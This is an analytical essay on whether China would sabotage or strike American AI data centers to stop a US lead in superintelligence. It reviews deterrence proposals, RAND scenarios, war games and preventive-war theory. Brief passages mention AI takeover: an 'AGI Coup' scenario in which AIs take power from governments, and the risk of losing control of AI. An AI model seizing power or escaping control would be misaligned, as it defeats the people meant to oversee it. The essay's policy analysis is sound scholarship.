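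Even an alarmed government would have to know how close its rival was. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that mutual assured AI malfunction relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centers, since a better algorithm could matter as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to build than leading American models, and senior American officials professed surprise.

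A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Each government might spread false information about its own progress. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's model may learn enough to copy it, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories are poorly guarded and Chinese companies have close ties to a secretive state.

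A government might mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or it might miss a real bid and lose. Arnold fears that a frightened government that can't tell the two apart will decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking. Its rival might expect this and strike first. But this spiral begins only if leaders consider domination by a rival worse than the likely results of attacking a nuclear power. If China's leaders feared war more, the same uncertainty would give them a reason to wait.

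Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their proposal at least offers inspections and other ways to see more. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage any project that crosses a line, but without inspections it cannot tell when a project has crossed it. The state might therefore have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which other countries would have good reason to resist as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja give a partial answer, which is that deterrence can start with each country's own spies and develop into a system of inspections. Deterrence would then depend at first on how good those spies are.

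### Where would China draw the line?

AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at recursion, meaning thousands of AIs doing research with no human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. Moving from AI that writes software on its own to AI that designs its successors might take very little time. Foreign spies would have to notice the change at once, even though developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do.

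Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia would probably fly its aircraft more boldly near NATO countries if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

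The power grid example shows that a vague threat can work, but it also gives a reason to doubt the prediction of Chinese sabotage. If American threats have kept China from attacking the grid, they might also keep it from attacking the data centers that the grid supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss this possibility.

### Would the threat be credible?

Wildeford and Delaney see the same American policy as a reason to doubt that China would attack. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore run some risk of nuclear war even with a cyberattack, a middle rung of the ladder, and a greater risk if it fired missiles at a data center. Its leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

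They also compare MAIM with MAD. In a nuclear war, each side could see the missiles coming, would know who had sent them, and could be nearly certain that its own weapons would survive and get through. None of this holds reliably for sabotage of AI. The victim may not know who did it, and the attacker may not know whether it worked. Governments also treat training an AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. For MAIM to work, many people would have to start seeing the training itself as the hostile act.

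Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with MAD has misled their critics. MAD deters an attack by threatening retaliation afterward, whereas MAIM works by sabotaging a dangerous project before it succeeds. An AI company whose training runs keep failing loses time whether or not it learns who is responsible. They also expect norms to adapt as officials understand the stakes, since MAD itself would have sounded absurd in 1930.

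This answers the objection about attribution. If anything, secrecy helps the saboteur by making it harder for the United States to retaliate. But even if MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation by the saboteur, its credibility still depends on how the saboteur expects the victim to respond. Delaney is more careful here, noting that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

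Delaney also gives the best case for expecting China to act boldly. Most governments put their own survival first, and the United States has a history of pursuing regime change. It could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney considers whether American companies could train their AIs to refuse to help topple foreign governments and to block the creation of any AI without that safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

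These are good reasons for China to fear an American monopoly. Because of them, China might accept more risk than usual, but we can't infer how much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are rightly cautious and expect only that states in such a race would *consider* sabotage and kinetic strikes.

The general argument may fit Russia better than China, which can still build its own models. Delaney notes that Russia has little hope of competing in AI by other means, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

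### Would delay be enough?

MIRI's main objection is that Chinese sabotage would probably slow an American project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance throughout training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, often cited as the great success of cyber sabotage, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, China and the United States often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep progressing, but more slowly.

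If superintelligence would bring world domination, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe, a delay of some months may not persuade a country to give up. That premise would justify the fear of losing the race, but it would also make the United States harder to deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related point in an earlier RAND commentary. A country that stops its own AI program loses roughly what it would lose if a rival crippled the program, so it has little to lose by continuing.

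Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend money and effort protecting itself, and might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could consider what to do next. They do not believe any state would race at all costs if it expected such a response.

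This is a sensible defense of the proposal, but it supports a weaker claim than the original prediction. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no power will dare to seek a monopoly, while the reply allows that a power may seek one anyway and find it slower and more expensive. MIRI thinks the stronger claim would require expanding the threat from disrupting the project to punishing the country, with attacks on targets beyond AI. Abecassis expects such threats to be more dangerous and less stable.

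MIRI's essay has a better argument for restraint, which is that leaders are often averse to risk. The United States might decline to race because the project could well fail, or start a war, even if the average result of racing looked attractive. But China's leaders may be just as averse to risk, and they would have to start the attacks. Abecassis also warns that fear of a rival's superintelligence could push leaders to take gambles they would normally refuse. He calls for more study of how Chinese leaders differ from Americans in their perceptions, values and tolerance of risk.

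### Stability, and Mazarr's alternative

The RAND critics also fear that MAIM would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would still watch the other's progress with near-paranoid attention, ready to attack on ambiguous signs. They warn the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The leading side would also have a reason to hurry, since it could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival acted.

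Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defense. They also argue that frightened states will threaten each other whether or not anyone recommends it, so the only choice is whether the threats are orderly. That second argument works only if the prediction is correct. If Beijing is not currently inclined to attack American AI projects, teaching both governments to treat AI training as a cause for sabotage would create a new danger.

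Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly, with large gains in some fields and slow ones in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly, and new weapons would still take years to manufacture. On this view, neither country could gain absolute dominance at a single moment, so neither would reach a point where it had to attack or submit.

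Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Above all, it would protect itself by dispersing, hiding and hardening its AI infrastructure and by preparing society for AI-enabled attacks, including attacks by terrorists. He argues that this is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War, when each side could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI industry more resilient.

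Hendrycks and Khoja would see a danger that rivals would interpret heavily protected data centers as the start of a secret dash for superintelligence. Whether they would depends largely on how fast AI improves. Hardening is ordinary prudence if progress is gradual, but if progress is sudden, a hardened project is what a trailing country would fear most. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if they were wrong. He hopes the slow, uneven course of AI will be obvious enough to calm them, but admits that promises between two governments that trust each other so little would not be enough.

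### How much risk must Beijing seem willing to take?

Deterrence depends on how much risk Washington thinks Beijing will take, and Washington may be wrong. Even if China were prepared to fight, it would fail to deter the United States if Americans thought it was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. China could make its threats more believable by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating, but it would have to accept some risk of war.

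The danger depends on which attacks would be enough to stop an American lead. If hidden sabotage could repeatedly ruin American training runs, Beijing's main risk would be discovery. If sabotage only caused delays, Beijing would have to threaten something worse. Delaney points out that China apparently cannot launch a long-range conventional strike that the United States would know was not nuclear. To threaten an American data center with long-range missiles, Chinese leaders would have to be willing to let American commanders guess whether the warheads were nuclear.

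The proposal includes putting data centers in remote places and establishing an escalation ladder that both sides understand. These measures would make an attack less likely to lead to war, so Beijing could threaten one without seeming reckless. Without them, a Chinese threat to stop an American project by force will restrain Washington only if Washington believes that Beijing would accept a real chance of war, possibly a nuclear one.

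## How do think-tank scenarios and war games depict the Chinese response?

American national security institutes have published scenarios, mathematical models and games about the race to AGI. Few of them show China attacking because the United States is ahead. The clearest case is one of RAND's eight AGI futures, in which Beijing fears permanent decline and takes radical action. Some of the most explicit discussion of bombing data centers is in an American report on what the United States might do if China were ahead.

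### One war among eight futures

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts its scenarios by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. It assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

| Scenario | Who leads in AGI | What happens to China |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies | It struggles to keep up without enough chips and other inputs |
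| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about equally | It races, arms itself and competes for influence |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | It loses power to nonstate groups, as does the United States |
| The Corked Bottle | Nobody, because of a treaty | It signs the treaty and quietly evades it, as does the United States |
| The New '90s | The United States, by more than a year | It falls further behind |
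| Authoritarian Advantage | China | It gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies, then the AIs themselves | It loses power to the AIs, as does the United States |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States | It takes radical action, perhaps over Taiwan |

The United States clearly leads China in three of these futures, and China uses force in only one of them. The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing are the most useful to compare because a single country leads in both.

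In The New '90s, the American government works closely with AI companies and takes direct control of AI development. Other countries end up more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it, while American military power grows. China does nothing to stop this. Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries have become too weak to challenge it, but a China a year or two behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons. They also don't discuss the period before the American lead becomes overwhelming, when a frightened government would have the most reason to act.

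In Mushroom Cloud Computing, Chinese leaders see their relative power declining because of America's lead in AI, changes in its military forces, and its controls on advanced chips. They fear economic strangulation, losing control at home, and falling behind for good, and conclude that they must do something drastic.

Chip controls are one possible reason China stays safely behind in The New '90s, but they are part of the pressure that drives China to act in Mushroom Cloud Computing. An American official would want to know what makes the same policy lead to American dominance in one scenario and conflict in the other, but Pavel and colleagues do not explain this.

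In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China "might" act to claim power and resources, perhaps by threatening to take Taiwan by force, and the conflict "could" get out of control. Despite its title, the scenario does not describe a nuclear war, or even a strike on an American data center. It is also meant to illustrate a halt to AGI development, but Pavel and colleagues do not describe how the halt happens. They do note that the halt depends on the assumption that controlling a few key parts of the AI industry is enough to hold back a rival. If that assumption is wrong, they expect AGI to spread to many countries and groups instead.

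### How well do the historical cases fit?

Pavel and colleagues support this scenario mainly with history. Their closest comparison is Japan in 1941, which was under American economic sanctions and chose war over decline. They also cite the 2003 American invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet sabotage in Iran as evidence that states will take serious military risks to keep rivals from acquiring powerful technology.

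In the Iraq and Iran examples, a superpower acted against a much weaker country. Japan is the only one of the three examples in which the weaker country attacked the stronger one, so most of the argument depends on it. But Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, and the American oil embargo threatened to leave its navy without fuel. Chip controls slow Chinese AI without threatening to immobilize the Chinese navy.

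Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. They add that these restraints could fail if Chinese leaders thought AGI was decisive enough for long-term national power. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how decisive AGI would have to seem and how large a risk of nuclear war the leaders would accept. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, China's arsenal also gives Beijing less reason to fear falling behind.

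The interviews behind the study provide little evidence about Chinese leaders. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly experts in AI, and acknowledge that the scenarios may therefore overemphasize technical matters. They began with a different set of possible futures, including one in which a single country or alliance controls AGI and the others "are left out in the AGI cold." The interviewers asked which future was most likely and which was preferable, but their list of questions did not include how an excluded country would respond.

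Pavel and colleagues looked for the outcomes with the greatest impact, including unlikely ones, and say they are not making predictions. One war among their eight scenarios therefore does not mean a 12.5 percent chance of war. They want to expose the assumptions behind each future so that policymakers can watch for signs that an assumption is failing. This is a good reason to include a Chinese attack even if it is improbable.

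They first advise policymakers to maintain American leadership in AI, which helps in several of the futures that favor the United States but provokes China in the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. They say that policy will have to balance competition with stability, but they don't say how large a lead would be too large.

### Conflict as a risk to manage

Other work from RAND treats conflict as a danger to plan for, without describing how it would start. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced an AI that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of human programmers. Such an AI could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. The testimony draws on a February 2025 paper by Mitre and Joel Predd.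 Their list of problems runs from "wonder weapons", meaning sudden military advantages from AGI, to instability.

The instability could begin before anyone has AGI. According to NSI (2025), which summarized a talk Mitre gave under the same title, countries rushing to be first could start an arms race and become more likely to miscalculate. Mitre also stressed that solving one of the five problems can make another worse. For example, a crash program to get wonder weapons before China might protect the United States from a surprise but make Beijing more afraid of one. A Chinese attack is at most one possible form of the instability Mitre has in mind, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

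Frelinger and Mueller similarly blame the all-out race on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain, and build new defenses against weapons that a rival develops with AI.

These defenses are meant for a China that may become aggressive because its fast-improving AI-enabled forces make it confident, whereas in Mushroom Cloud Computing, China attacks because it expects to grow weaker. Resilience would help in both cases. If destroying a few data centers could not stop American AI, a desperate government would have less reason to try, and a confident one would have fewer easy targets. Frelinger and Mueller can therefore recommend resilience without settling how bold Chinese leaders are.

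### Sabotage in a mathematical model

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats sabotage as a standard move for both the United States and China. It models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. In the simplest version, the two countries would get the most economic growth if both cooperated, but each sabotages the other.

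To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country gains 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gains 4 and its victim gains 1. Sabotaging then raises a country's gain from 3 to 4 if its rival cooperates, and from 1 to 2 if its rival sabotages. Each country does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and each gains 2 instead of 3.

These payoffs leave out the chance that sabotage starts a war. If a war would reduce each country's payoff by 100, sabotage would stop being worthwhile once it added more than a 1 percent chance of war. If a war would reduce it by only 10, the limit would be 10 percent. Whether the players sabotage each other therefore depends on how likely and how bad the modeler thinks a war would be. A model of this kind can show what Chinese leaders would do if they had certain preferences, but the modeler has to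 get those preferences from outside the model.

Later versions of the RAND model add wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, since repetition often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Players who expect to meet again have to worry about being punished for cheating. In a race to AGI, however, the winner may become so strong that the loser can never punish it.

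In another RAND model, each country chooses whether to speed up its AGI program. It weighs the perceived advantage of being first against perceived risks, including losing control of the AI and instability that leads to war between great powers. The players in the first model choose sabotage, but war in this one is a possible consequence of racing. We can't learn from either model whether China's actual leaders would order an attack.

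### Who plays China?

A war game can replace a modeler's assumptions with players' decisions, so it matters who the players are and which country they represent.

RAND has run a series of games called Day After AGI. Girven counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. Sessions last two hours, so this works out to about 13 players in each. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president. They face a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and recommend what the United States should do.

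The players in this format represent only the United States. The designers write China's actions into the crisis beforehand, so no player has to decide for Beijing whether a strike is worth the risk. More play would not show how often a Chinese team would choose sabotage or war.

The games can still show how beliefs affect Americans. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first urged a more aggressive American response, as Predd, Chessen and Smith report in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Chinese officials with the same belief might also become more aggressive than they otherwise would be, but the game does not show how cautious they are to begin with. A more aggressive response could also mean spending more on AI rather than attacking the other country.

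*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about AI races, has teams for different countries. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

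This was the moderator's judgment about China, and the players had to accept it as fact in the game. Even if the judgment was good, someone who reported that the game had ended in a crisis over Taiwan would partly be reporting what the moderator already believed. The same problem arises whenever a moderator decides how a government that no player represents reacts.

In a related game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders alongside congressional and other policy staff, according to a participant's account in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. In the scenario, American politicians were demanding retaliation, and American ships had begun patrolling with Taiwan's navy. Intelligence suggested that the American president was about to declare an alliance with Taiwan and station troops there.

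The Hoover game was about the use of AI in a war, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an American lead in AGI. Its players responded to ships and possible troop deployments near China's coast, which any Chinese general would recognize as a threat. An unreleased model in an American laboratory would be much harder to observe, and Chinese leaders might disagree about whether it mattered. Players who chose war in the Hoover game might well wait if the game were about AGI.

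### What can a game tell us about real leaders?

War games are a good way to find possibilities that planners have overlooked. An American team might think a chip ban is a moderate step, then learn that the Chinese team sees it as the beginning of a siege. The teams might also find that a message meant to reassure the other side alarmed it instead. One session is enough to show that such a misunderstanding is possible.

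Getting a probability from a game is much harder. If teams playing China attacked in 5 of 20 sessions, the 25 percent rate would describe those players in that scenario, and different players or a different scenario could change it. Designers often write a crisis that forces a quick decision, because players would learn little about crises from two hours of patient diplomacy. This probably makes conflict more common in games than in real life.

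The players also lack the incentives of real leaders. They may be bolder than the people they represent, because a nuclear war in the game does not harm them. But they may also be too cautious, since they would not lose their power or their lives if an American AI helped to overthrow the Communist Party. There is no reason to assume that these errors cancel out.

Recruiting China specialists would also help with mirror-imaging. American AI researchers playing Chinese leaders might assume that Beijing thinks about superintelligence as they do. Specialists would know more about how the Party makes decisions and what it has said about AI, but they too would have to guess how its leaders would behave in a situation no government has faced.

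Organizers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. They might run the same scenario with AI researchers playing China in some sessions and China specialists in others. They could also tell half the teams playing China that AGI was a month away and the other half that it was five years away. If the teams with a month attacked much more often, that would be evidence that time pressure makes an attack more likely, though the attack rates would remain unreliable.

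### What if China were ahead?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has considered the reverse case, in which the United States acts to stop a Chinese AGI project. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that the US government rehearse the decision to intervene, including what would justify it and what means it could use. The report also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets it first.

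The body of the report lists physical attack as the last of several ways to intervene, but the summary does not tell the government to bomb China, despite headlines such as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to *Съветник на Обама*, from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he reasons that states already tolerate cyberattacks to some extent as activity short of war. He calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option and says that bombing would cross an important threshold in relations between the two countries.

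Stokes himself gives reasons for caution. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also says that AGI may arrive without a clear or visible moment, which would make it hard to know when to intervene. Mazarr, whose criticism of threats against AI projects applies to both countries, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

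Stokes also finds in the report that AGI is becoming more important in Beijing's AI policy, but that it does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If he is right, Chinese leaders may be slower than American writers expect to treat an American AGI project as a mortal threat. They might also care more about losing access to chips they need for other purposes.

TechRadar fairly asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers if the United States may bomb Chinese ones. The report's passage on sabotage refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", which covers an American project as well as a Chinese one. But the two countries would not face the same choice. The United States has the larger nuclear arsenal and bombers that can deliver conventional weapons over long distances. Delaney noted that China apparently lacks a long-range strike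 that the United States would recognize as conventional. American willingness to consider strikes would therefore be weak evidence that China would carry them out. Stokes is also proposing only to study strikes, not to launch them.

Dir.bg criticizes the report for not considering how China would probably respond if the United States bombed Chinese data centers. This criticism is more serious than Futurism's complaint, relayed in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, that AGI "remains a fantasy". Stokes does not predict that AGI will arrive, and a government may sensibly prepare for something it considers unlikely. But a government cannot judge whether an attack is worthwhile without estimating the response. The kind of exercise Stokes recommends could help with that estimate if it had a capable team playing China.

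*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a hostile reply in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compares the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and emphasizes that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It warns that the global digital order will collapse once governments can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. If Chinese leaders applied that principle to themselves, they could not bomb American data centers either. A public article is weak evidence of what they would do if they thought they were about to lose the race, but it shows that Chinese state media treat such strikes as a step toward nuclear war.

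## How much risk would Chinese leaders have to accept?

Chinese leaders who bombed an American data center would be risking nuclear war to escape American domination. How much risk makes sense to them depends on how bad they think domination would be, how likely they think it is, and how much an attack would reduce that likelihood. Writers who depict a Chinese attack rarely give these estimates, but simple arithmetic shows roughly what they would have to be for an attack to make sense.

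### Why would a declining state attack?

War is wasteful, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could usually do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides its weaknesses, so the two may disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Fearon himself doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

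Suppose two countries divide 100 units of wealth every year. If they fought today, each could expect to get 40 units a year from now on, after the costs of war. From next year, one of them will be strong enough to take everything. This rising country can offer the other all 100 units this year to keep the peace, but it can't credibly promise anything afterward. If the declining country considers only the first two years, it expects 100 units from peace and 80 from war, so it takes the offer. If it considers five years, it expects 100 from peace and 200 from war, so it fights. An even split every year would leave both countries better off than war, but the rising country would not keep to it.

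*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) gives a more general model, in which preventive war is more likely when the shift in power is larger or the war would do less damage. War is unavoidable if it would do little enough harm to the declining side, which loses its incentive to attack if the harm would be great enough. In between, the rising side may be able to prevent war by offering its rival concessions in advance. A war between nuclear powers would be about as destructive as wars get, so the model gives a reason to expect very little preventive war between China and the United States.

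Delaney doubts that American promises would hold once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help by enabling countries to make binding commitments. But both governments would need to trust that technology before the American lead became decisive, when they would trust each other least.

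Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the great wars of modern history were usually started by dominant military powers because they expected a steep and unavoidable decline. In his account, German leaders wanted war in 1914 because they had the best army in Europe and expected Russia, with its larger population and territory, to overtake them. Many historians dispute this. Copeland also thinks declining states often try something milder first, such as building more weapons or provoking a crisis, and turn to major war when nothing else seems likely to stop the decline.

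China fits only part of this description. In the AI scenarios it faces a steep decline, but it isn't the dominant military power. Copeland allows that rough equality can be enough when there are only two great powers, since the attacker doesn't have to worry about others joining in. But the German generals of 1914 could hope to end the danger by defeating Russia and France, while China's leaders could not expect to defeat the United States. At best they could expect to set back a research program, and they would then face an angry and heavily armed United States.

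### Burdette and Demelash on AGI

The fullest application of this theory to AI is Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper from May 2025. They take a political rather than a technical approach, assuming that rapid progress toward AGI continues and asking how this would affect international stability. They think a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival and considers force an effective and worthwhile way to stop the shift.

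They identify four variables:

- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of those ways would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war

According to the study, as quoted in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. They would also have to expect it to change things quickly and give whoever gets it first a lasting advantage. A country that is behind has more reason to attack if AI improves itself and transforms the military balance within months than if it spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaving time to catch up.

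The study also describes two beliefs that leaders would need to hold before they might "roll the iron dice" and use force. The first is that AGI would put them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. The second is that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. American writers on AI discuss the first belief at length and the second much less. A Chinese leader who held only the first would fear American AGI but have no reason to attack.

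Clark concludes that the danger depends mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled," slang for convinced that AGI will change everything. This puts too much weight on one of the four variables. Convinced leaders might still think that a strike would fail, that their losses would be too great, or that the rival would leave their country alone. But Clark does point out that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack. One remedy in the study avoids this problem because it works whatever leaders believe about AGI. If developers spread their work over many hardened data centers with spare capacity, a preventive attack would be harder to carry out and would achieve less.

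Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a preventive war is more likely if a country is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than if a country is trying to prevent one. A later version published by RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same two conclusions.

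The second conclusion implies that if the United States gets AGI first, it is more likely than China to attack, to keep China from getting AGI too. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI can see what the technology does and knows what it would lose by sharing it, whereas a country trying to stop a rival has to act on a forecast. Another is that the country with AGI may have better weapons and defenses by then, so attacking would do it less harm.

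*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts sabotage short of war, so the first conclusion does not directly contradict it. A 2 percent chance of war between nuclear powers would count as low, but it would still be worth a great deal of effort to reduce.

### How far could China fall?

The size of the expected shift depends on what AGI could do against a nuclear-armed country. Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. His argument appears in the essays by Kreps and colleagues, which were commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. If Fearon is right, China's power could fall only so far, because China could still threaten American cities. In terms of his earlier theory, the rising power could never claim all 100 units.

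Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves. An attack on American data centers would do little about that danger, which would arise wherever the technology spread. But his concern about subversion suggests a gap in the reassurance. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they're much less useful against a foreign campaign to turn a population or an army against its government. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls to a coup without ever having a reason to launch its missiles.

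Like Karl Mueller, Miles Brundage worries that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI. In his essay, he warns that a state that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first." So even if Fearon is right about the technology, China's leaders might not be persuaded and could still attack.

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" of losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They add a path to war that does not depend on decline, in which a country might enter a confrontation weaker than it knew because its computers had been secretly compromised beforehand. Since AI is also hard to measure, both sides could go to war expecting to win, which is the other cause of war that Fearon identified in 1995. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States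 could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, but they regard AGI's effect on international relations as very hard to predict.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also gave the danger of losing control as a reason for Beijing to fear an American project. That danger would equally be a reason for Beijing to slow down its own project.

### An illustrative calculation

The variables that Burdette and Demelash identify can go into a simple formula. It is only an illustration, and neither they nor anyone else has measured the numbers that follow. Let

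- *p* be the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage
- *q* be the chance that it would then use that advantage against Beijing
- *r* be the share of this danger that an attack would remove
- *L* be the loss to China's leaders if the danger came true
- *w* be the chance that the attack would bring major war
- *W* be the loss from that war
- *c* be the other costs of attacking, such as sanctions

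If China waits, its expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*. If it attacks, it removes the share *r* of that loss but adds an expected loss from war, *w* × *W*, and the other costs. Attacking is therefore better than waiting when

*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *w* × *W* + *c*

Suppose that Chinese leaders consider American domination as bad as a major war (*L* = *W*) and that the other costs are zero. The highest risk of war they should accept is then *p* × *q* × *r*. If they see a 50 percent chance of a decisive American advantage and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it against them, and they expect an attack to remove a quarter of the danger, they should accept a risk of war of up to 5 percent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If all three numbers are 0.9, they should accept a risk of up to about 73 percent.

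| What Chinese leaders believe | *p* | *q* | *r* | Highest risk of war worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much is uncertain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| A decisive American lead is very likely | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 9% |
| The United States would very likely exploit a lead | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 11% |
| An attack would remove most of the danger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18% |
| A lead and its exploitation are both very likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 20% |
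| All of these | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

The leaders in every row have the same values and attitude to risk, and differ only in what they believe. They all consider domination as bad as war and weigh a loss by its probability. Yet an observer would probably call the leaders in the last row reckless for accepting a 70 percent chance of war, and those in the first row cautious for refusing a 6 percent chance.

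Changing the leaders' values instead of their beliefs has a smaller effect unless the change is extreme. To accept a 73 percent risk while keeping the beliefs in the first row, they would have to consider American domination nearly 15 times as bad as a major war, which might itself be nuclear. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states in a winner-takes-all race would regard losing their sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the threat of destruction would no longer deter them. But if leaders with the beliefs in the first row considered domination twice as bad as war, they would accept a risk of only 10 percent and still refuse most of the gambles in the scenarios.

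The effectiveness of an attack also limits how much risk Chinese leaders should accept. If an attack would remove only a quarter of the danger, they should accept no more than a 25 percent risk of war, even if they were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage and use it against them. A scenario in which a desperate China fires missiles therefore makes sense only if China expects the missiles to work, and whether they would work doesn't depend on how frightened its leaders are.

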